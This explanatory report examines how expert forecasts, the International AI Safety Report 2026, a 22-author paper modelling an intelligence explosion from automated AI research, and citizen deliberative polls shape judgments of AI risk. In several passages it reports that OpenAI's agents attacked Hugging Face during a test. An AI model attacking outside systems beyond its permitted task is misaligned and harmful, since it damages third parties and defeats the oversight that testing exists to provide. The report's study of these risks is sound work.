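In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that this happens before 2100. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress on AI than the experts did.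 The comparison is loose because the people and the questions were different, but seeing AI progress over four years may have brought the groups closer on timing than the four months of debate did.

The experts may have converged on the wrong answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* suggests, based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel could also test whether people inside the industry know better, without requiring companies to reveal unpublished knowledge. If the industry members' short-term forecasts are consistently more accurate than the academics', that would be evidence that such knowledge matters.

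### Writing a report together

Experts can also try to agree on a text, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the largest attempt. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the series, which governments requested at a summit in Britain in 2023. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The British government commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

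The writers review existing research and have full discretion over the content, while the advisory panel gives "technical feedback only" on drafts. Unlike the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, which governments approve line by line, this report doesn't need government approval. Governments therefore can't delete sentences about AI that they find awkward, but they also haven't committed themselves to anything the report says. The report makes no policy recommendations, which removes one of the main reasons its contributors might argue.

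When the contributors disagree about the evidence, the text usually says that some experts think one thing and others another. It does not name or count the experts on each side, or print minority opinions. On the risk that people lose control of AI, it says that opinions vary widely but not whether the skeptics are a tenth of the contributors or half. FRI's method is better on this point because FRI publishes the size of the disagreement even when the method fails to reduce it.

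The report's 220 pages and 1,451 references make it very useful to a legislator who has no time to read the research. But it reviews mostly published work, so it can include little of what companies keep to themselves. Companies do take part. Australia's industry department, for example, lists the AI safety company Harmony Intelligence among the country's contributors on its *International AI Safety Report 2026* page. But a company scientist who knows of an unpublished result that contradicts a draft can hardly correct the draft without revealing the result.

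### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Twenty-two people published a joint paper on 28 September 2026 about what might happen if AI takes over AI research. The paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less. The 22 include Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic and a senior scientist at Microsoft. A fourth company author, the economist Anton Korinek, works at both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, adds that Dawn Song, whom the paper lists under her university, is also a vice president at Meta, and that everyone wrote in a personal capacity.

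They agreed that such an explosion is possible through better software alone, that it could be extremely dangerous, and that it has not started. They also agreed that governments urgently need to see more of what happens inside the companies, develop ways to slow or direct the process, and prepare for its effects. These are strong positions for employees of competing companies to sign, particularly the request for limits on their own work.

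They left open whether the explosion will happen. Each improvement in AI software gives a company more and better automated researchers, who can then improve the software again. But new ideas also get harder to find. In their model, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

where λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up the work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is called r. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress slows down even with every researcher automated.

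Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Software quality would first double in 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today. But for two of the three areas, the plausible values of r include numbers below 1, so the evidence allows for a gradual slowdown as well as an explosion. If λ were 0.9, each doubling would take about 8 percent longer than the last, and the tenth would take nearly nine months.

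Chan and colleagues explain why r is so uncertain. The estimates come from a period when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Other obstacles could slow progress. Companies might lack the computing power for experiments or the data for training, some tasks might be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues write that the evidence on most of these obstacles is mixed, indirect or missing.

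### Arguments without unpublished facts

People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped to write this paper, contributing arguments and judgement, but it contains no unpublished company data. Its figures on automation, such as the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes, come from reports the companies had already released.

This matters because companies could supply the missing facts. To estimate r better, researchers need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues say that much of this data exists only inside the companies, and they want governments to consider making companies report it. Some of the people making this proposal presumably work at companies that hold the data. They had good reasons not to use it, since they were not writing for their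 employers and the figures would interest competitors. But readers might wrongly assume that a text by company insiders draws on inside knowledge.

Their signatures are still weak evidence of the risk. OpenAI's chief scientist has seen the internal figures, and he would have had little reason to sign if they clearly ruled out an intelligence explosion. But he might also believe the warning for other reasons, and outsiders can't tell from his signature how large the risk is.

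The FRI studies had the same limitation. Their participants could exchange only reasons and public evidence, most of which well-informed people had already seen. Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement comes from missing facts by showing both sides two or three unpublished test results in confidence during a debate. Evaluators with access to several companies might be able to arrange this without revealing which companies the results came from.

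### What a joint text can hide

Chan and colleagues don't give each author's estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion is, so readers can't tell whether the 22 people nearly agree or only found wording that suited everyone. An author who thinks it is 5 percent likely and another who thinks it is 70 percent likely could both sign a sentence saying that the possibility "warrants serious further attention". The paper also doesn't report what the authors believed before they started writing, so readers can't tell whether working together changed anyone's mind.

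Summaries also tend to omit doubts. The paper asks policymakers to consider several possible requirements for AI developers, including a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. The summary page, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among its examples of what to prioritise. A legislator who read only the summary could easily think that the authors had agreed on a speed limit.

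A joint text also favours the people its organisers invite. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, a Romanian news report, mentions that Yann LeCun took no part. He is often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, but is much less worried about it than they are. He may have been invited. But several of the authors had already published on intelligence explosions, and people who reject the idea seldom spend months writing about it.

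The paper's treatment of one critical essay is a better reason for concern. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who have ties to Google, argue that the usual picture of a single mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect intelligence to grow through many AI systems and people working together. Chan and colleagues cite the essay once, in their opening sentence, as an example of the long history of the idea that AI will design better AI. The two views are partly compatible, because the joint paper also imagines millions of automated researchers rather than one giant mind, but Chan and colleagues never mention that the essay disputes the usual picture.

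Organisers could easily fix some of this. Each author could privately give an estimate before the writing starts and another when it ends, and the paper could print both sets without names. Critics who refused to sign could have a page to explain why. Legislators would then know how much agreement there was, although it would look less impressive.

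## What changes when the public joins the discussion

Ordinary citizens have to live with whatever AI companies release, and they may be easier to persuade than the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates. Since 2023, companies and governments have asked groups of citizens to discuss AI under set rules, and employees of AI companies have warned the public directly.

### How a deliberative poll works

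People who answer an ordinary survey have often never thought about the subject. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, is meant to show what they would think if they had the time and information to consider it. In the method *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes, the organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefings and have them discuss the subject in small groups. The participants then question experts who disagree with each other, and take the survey again. Many organisers also use a control group, who answer both surveys without the briefing or discussion. If the control group's opinions change as much as the participants', the discussion probably made no difference.

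A citizens' assembly or citizens' jury follows similar steps, but it is usually smaller and lasts longer, and its members write recommendations together. Legislators can use these recommendations more easily than survey averages, but like the experts' joint papers, the recommendations can leave out how many people disagreed.

### The Meta forum of 2023

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom about 5,500 were interested in taking part. YouGov invited 3,974 of them to the forum and put 1,502 in the control group. Over a weekend, 1,545 people took part in the discussions, and 1,108 of the control group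 completed the second survey.

YouGov draws on people who have signed up to answer surveys, so the sample was not strictly random. The analysts adjusted the results for age, sex and education but couldn't fully correct for interest in AI. About 60 percent of participants had already used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which was probably far above the average in 2023. Chang and colleagues' claim that the results apply to each country's whole population is therefore too strong.

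The briefing set out 38 proposals with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee checked it and supplied many of the experts. Participants talked by video in small groups, where software managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet members to talk.

The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose from 40 to 60 percent in Germany and from 25 to 33 percent in Brazil. In Brazil, however, slightly fewer participants could say how chatbots work after the forum than before. The published quiz results include no figures for the control group, so part of the gains may have come from seeing the same questions twice.

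Changes in participants' opinions on the proposals can be compared with those in a control group. The table shows how much more participants' average ratings changed, on a scale from 0 to 10. An asterisk marks differences that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

| A chatbot should use past conversations to improve its service | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
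| Even if the user is not told | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| If the user is told | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.90* | 0.00 |
| If the user is told and can delete the history | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |

Participants turned against secret use of their data and towards use they could control. These shifts were sensible but not typical. Only 30 of 144 comparisons across the four countries showed a clear difference, and chance alone would produce about seven. Chang and colleagues argue that the unchanged opinions matter too, because people kept them after hearing opposing arguments.

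Some of the measured effects are also doubtful. The largest in Germany was a 1.01-point effect on support for chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants' support rose by 0.48 points while the control group's fell by 0.53, so more than half of the effect came from people who had not taken part. The two German groups also differed on 13 of the 36 proposals compared before the forum began. This is likely in part because only 39 percent of the people invited came, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who only answer a second survey.

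In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used the same data to compare pairs of people, checking whether the one who supported a proposal more strongly before the forum still did afterwards. On 93 percent of the questions, the order changed more among participants than in the control group. This suggests that people reconsidered individually rather than all just drifting towards the middle. The finding doesn't show that their new opinions were better, and it isn't fully independent of the Stanford analysis, because two of the five researchers worked on both.

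The control group's answers generally moved closer together, even though its members had not discussed anything. Among people who did take part in the discussion, answers sometimes moved closer together and sometimes further apart. Growing agreement is therefore a poor sign that a discussion has worked.

Goyal and colleagues compared 6,232 statements from a separate American forum in 2021 with later changes of opinion. Groups moved further towards the side that most speakers supported when those speakers justified their views, for instance with examples. New information made no comparable difference. The study can't prove cause and effect, but it suggests that giving people more facts may not be enough to change their minds.

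### What Meta did with the answers

According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the results influenced what its chatbots remember, the choice of a more neutral default style, and the notices that tell users how chatbots use their data. Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it. But the average rating for this was already between 6.9 and 7.9 before the discussion, so an ordinary survey would have given Meta the same answer. The discussion mainly increased support for letting people delete their history, which Meta's account does not mention.

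Meta makes a more specific claim about an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds, which it says "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public spaces. Outsiders have only the company's word for this. Meta could make such claims easier to check by publishing its plans before a forum and listing afterwards what it changed.

Meta published the results in full so that other companies and governments could use them (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). Public opinion is much easier for a company to share than a jailbreak, because it reveals nothing about how the company's models work.

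### From Anthropic's experiment to the forums of 2025

By 2024 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, which *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviewed. Anthropic's 2023 project went furthest in connecting the public's answers to a model. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Participants received no briefing and met no experts, so the exercise measured the opinions they already had. Anthropic turned the popular suggestions into a list of principles and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas matched those in the company's own list. In tests, this model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one of the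 public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. The change was small, but outsiders can trace it to the public's suggestions.

The most ambitious company exercise since then was a November 2025 forum on AI agents, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but became more open to it if the user had to approve each final action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not partners.

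Other organisers have chosen subjects closer to legislation. In October 2025 Stanford held a poll on Colorado's law about automated decisions in areas such as work, housing and health care. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The margin of error for the 52 Colorado participants is about 14 percentage points, so their results can show only large majorities.

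In Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). A 24-person Irish jury on AI in health care met over four months and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

### What the public knows and what it has to be told

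Citizens are well placed to judge what matters to them, how much risk they will accept and how AI is affecting their lives, but they can't supply facts that only developers have.

| Question | Who can best answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Should a chatbot remember conversations without saying so? | The public |
| How much risk to hospitals is acceptable in return for faster drug research? | The public, once it knows the likely size of both |
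| Are patients following a chatbot's wrong advice about doses? | Patients, nurses and pharmacists |
| How often does an unreleased model write a working cyberattack? | The developer, or an evaluator with access |
| Did staff overlook earlier warning signs? | The developer's staff and records |

Suppose an assembly decides that North may release a new model only if the yearly chance that someone uses it to shut down a hospital is below 1 in 1,000. North's engineers have no special skill at choosing that limit, but only North's test results can show whether the chance is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. If the briefing gives 1 in 10,000 and the correct figure is 1 in 100, the assembly will approve a model ten times as dangerous as its limit allows.

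Outside reviewers can remove errors and one-sided arguments from a briefing, but they can't add test results they haven't seen. What has already been disclosed therefore limits the quality of a public discussion of AI risk.

The organisers' choice of questions matters at least as much. Meta's 2023 proposals all concerned how chatbots behave towards users, and none covered whether Meta should release a more capable model or which safety tests it should publish. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the questions for the 2025 forum were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests, a danger that neither question covered.

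The organisers don't seem to have tried a different briefing, so it is hard to say how much one would have changed these results. A future forum could give half of its groups a briefing written by the companies and the other half one written by their critics. Any difference between the two halves' conclusions would help readers judge how much weight to give them.

### Consultation with and without power

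In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) think that organisers can use citizen panels to win approval for their existing plans. They observed a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds and a 2024 panel on AI run by the Belgian government during its presidency of the EU Council. Both panels introduced the technology through presentations that resembled a trade show, and both produced recommendations largely in line with the EU's existing policy of investing in it. Petit and Oleart call this citizenwashing, meaning that an authority appears to act for citizens without seriously considering what they say. They also object that panels of randomly chosen individuals leave out trade unions, parties and campaign groups, which are better able to challenge the organisers.

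Petit and Oleart accept that agreement with existing policy does not prove manipulation, since citizens may simply have liked the policy. No comparison panel heard a more critical presentation. But their worry about manipulation applies even more to a company, which chooses the subject, pays for the event and decides alone what to do with the answers.

A deliberative poll can settle a decision, as one did in South Korea in 2017. The new president had promised to stop building two nuclear reactors. The government suspended the work, asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish them, and agreed to respect the outcome. The panel favoured finishing the reactors, and construction resumed. The discussion hardly changed the balance of opinion. Among those who had chosen a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0 percent before the panel received any information and 59.2 percent at the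 end, according to figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). Most of the change was among the undecided. The panel mattered because the government had committed itself in advance, although the government may also have welcomed a way out of an expensive promise.

The same paper tested a cheaper alternative, in which AI agents built from the real panel's records debated the reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. A company that consulted simulated citizens instead of real ones could therefore easily misjudge what the public thinks.

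Ireland has given assemblies influence in another way, by putting some of their proposals to a referendum. In 2018, for example, voters made the final decision on abortion. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No AI company is known to have promised to follow a forum's conclusions the way the Korean government did.

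### Warnings from inside the companies

Employees can tell the public what they think without waiting for a forum. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 people at frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Willison (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one.

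The statement exposed no hidden facts and some of the signatories' bosses supported it, so it was not whistleblowing in the usual sense. Amodei signed it, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the idea but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future". The signatures show that concern is widespread among people who build these models. Like those on the September paper about an intelligence explosion, however, they don't reveal the evidence behind that concern.

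Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, took a greater personal risk. He wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* NDTV reported that he resigned before his shares had vested. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his claim is correct.

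The law protects little of this speech. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It does not protect a post on X or list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees may safely report. European law is broader and can protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

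Contracts can silence people too. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them.

### Hoax, marketing or honest warning

After Amodei and other company leaders called for a slower pace in September, President Trump said the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world was a "hoax". According to WLRN, he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. But such a call can be evidence that the leaders believe the risk is real, because people rarely ask for rules that could ruin them unless they are worried.

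Critics of the industry have long said that its warnings are a form of marketing. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors. This is a plausible explanation for vague statements by chief executives. It explains less well why an employee would resign and lose money, or why nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in 2026 urging their companies to resist the US military's demands for looser limits on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were negotiating for military work at the time. A warning can be good marketing and still be true, so it is better to judge it by whether the company publishes evidence that others can check.

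Many people doubt what companies tell them about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Just Capital (2026) reviewed 1,002 large American companies and found that they disclosed little about the AI issues that matter most to the public. People who distrust companies may reject the companies' warnings as well as their reassurances.

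Nobody seems to have measured whether the warnings of 2026 changed public opinion. A Just Capital (2026) survey in April, before the July letter, found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to benefit society within five years, up from 58 percent the previous autumn. In Just Capital's August survey, only 26 percent thought a broader economic downturn would be a major problem if AI development paused. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show a change in opinion. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the poll combined the two subjects, and a voter may care about data centres because of electricity bills. To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers could show the July letter to a random half of a survey sample and compare the two halves'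 answers.

Legislators in Congress seem to have responded more to a documented incident than to predictions, even predictions from people who build the models. WLRN lists two major bills, one for audits of AI developers and one for a compulsory means of shutting models down. Their sponsors introduced both on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission and five days before the employees' letter. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler also cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced a bill on AI agents in September.
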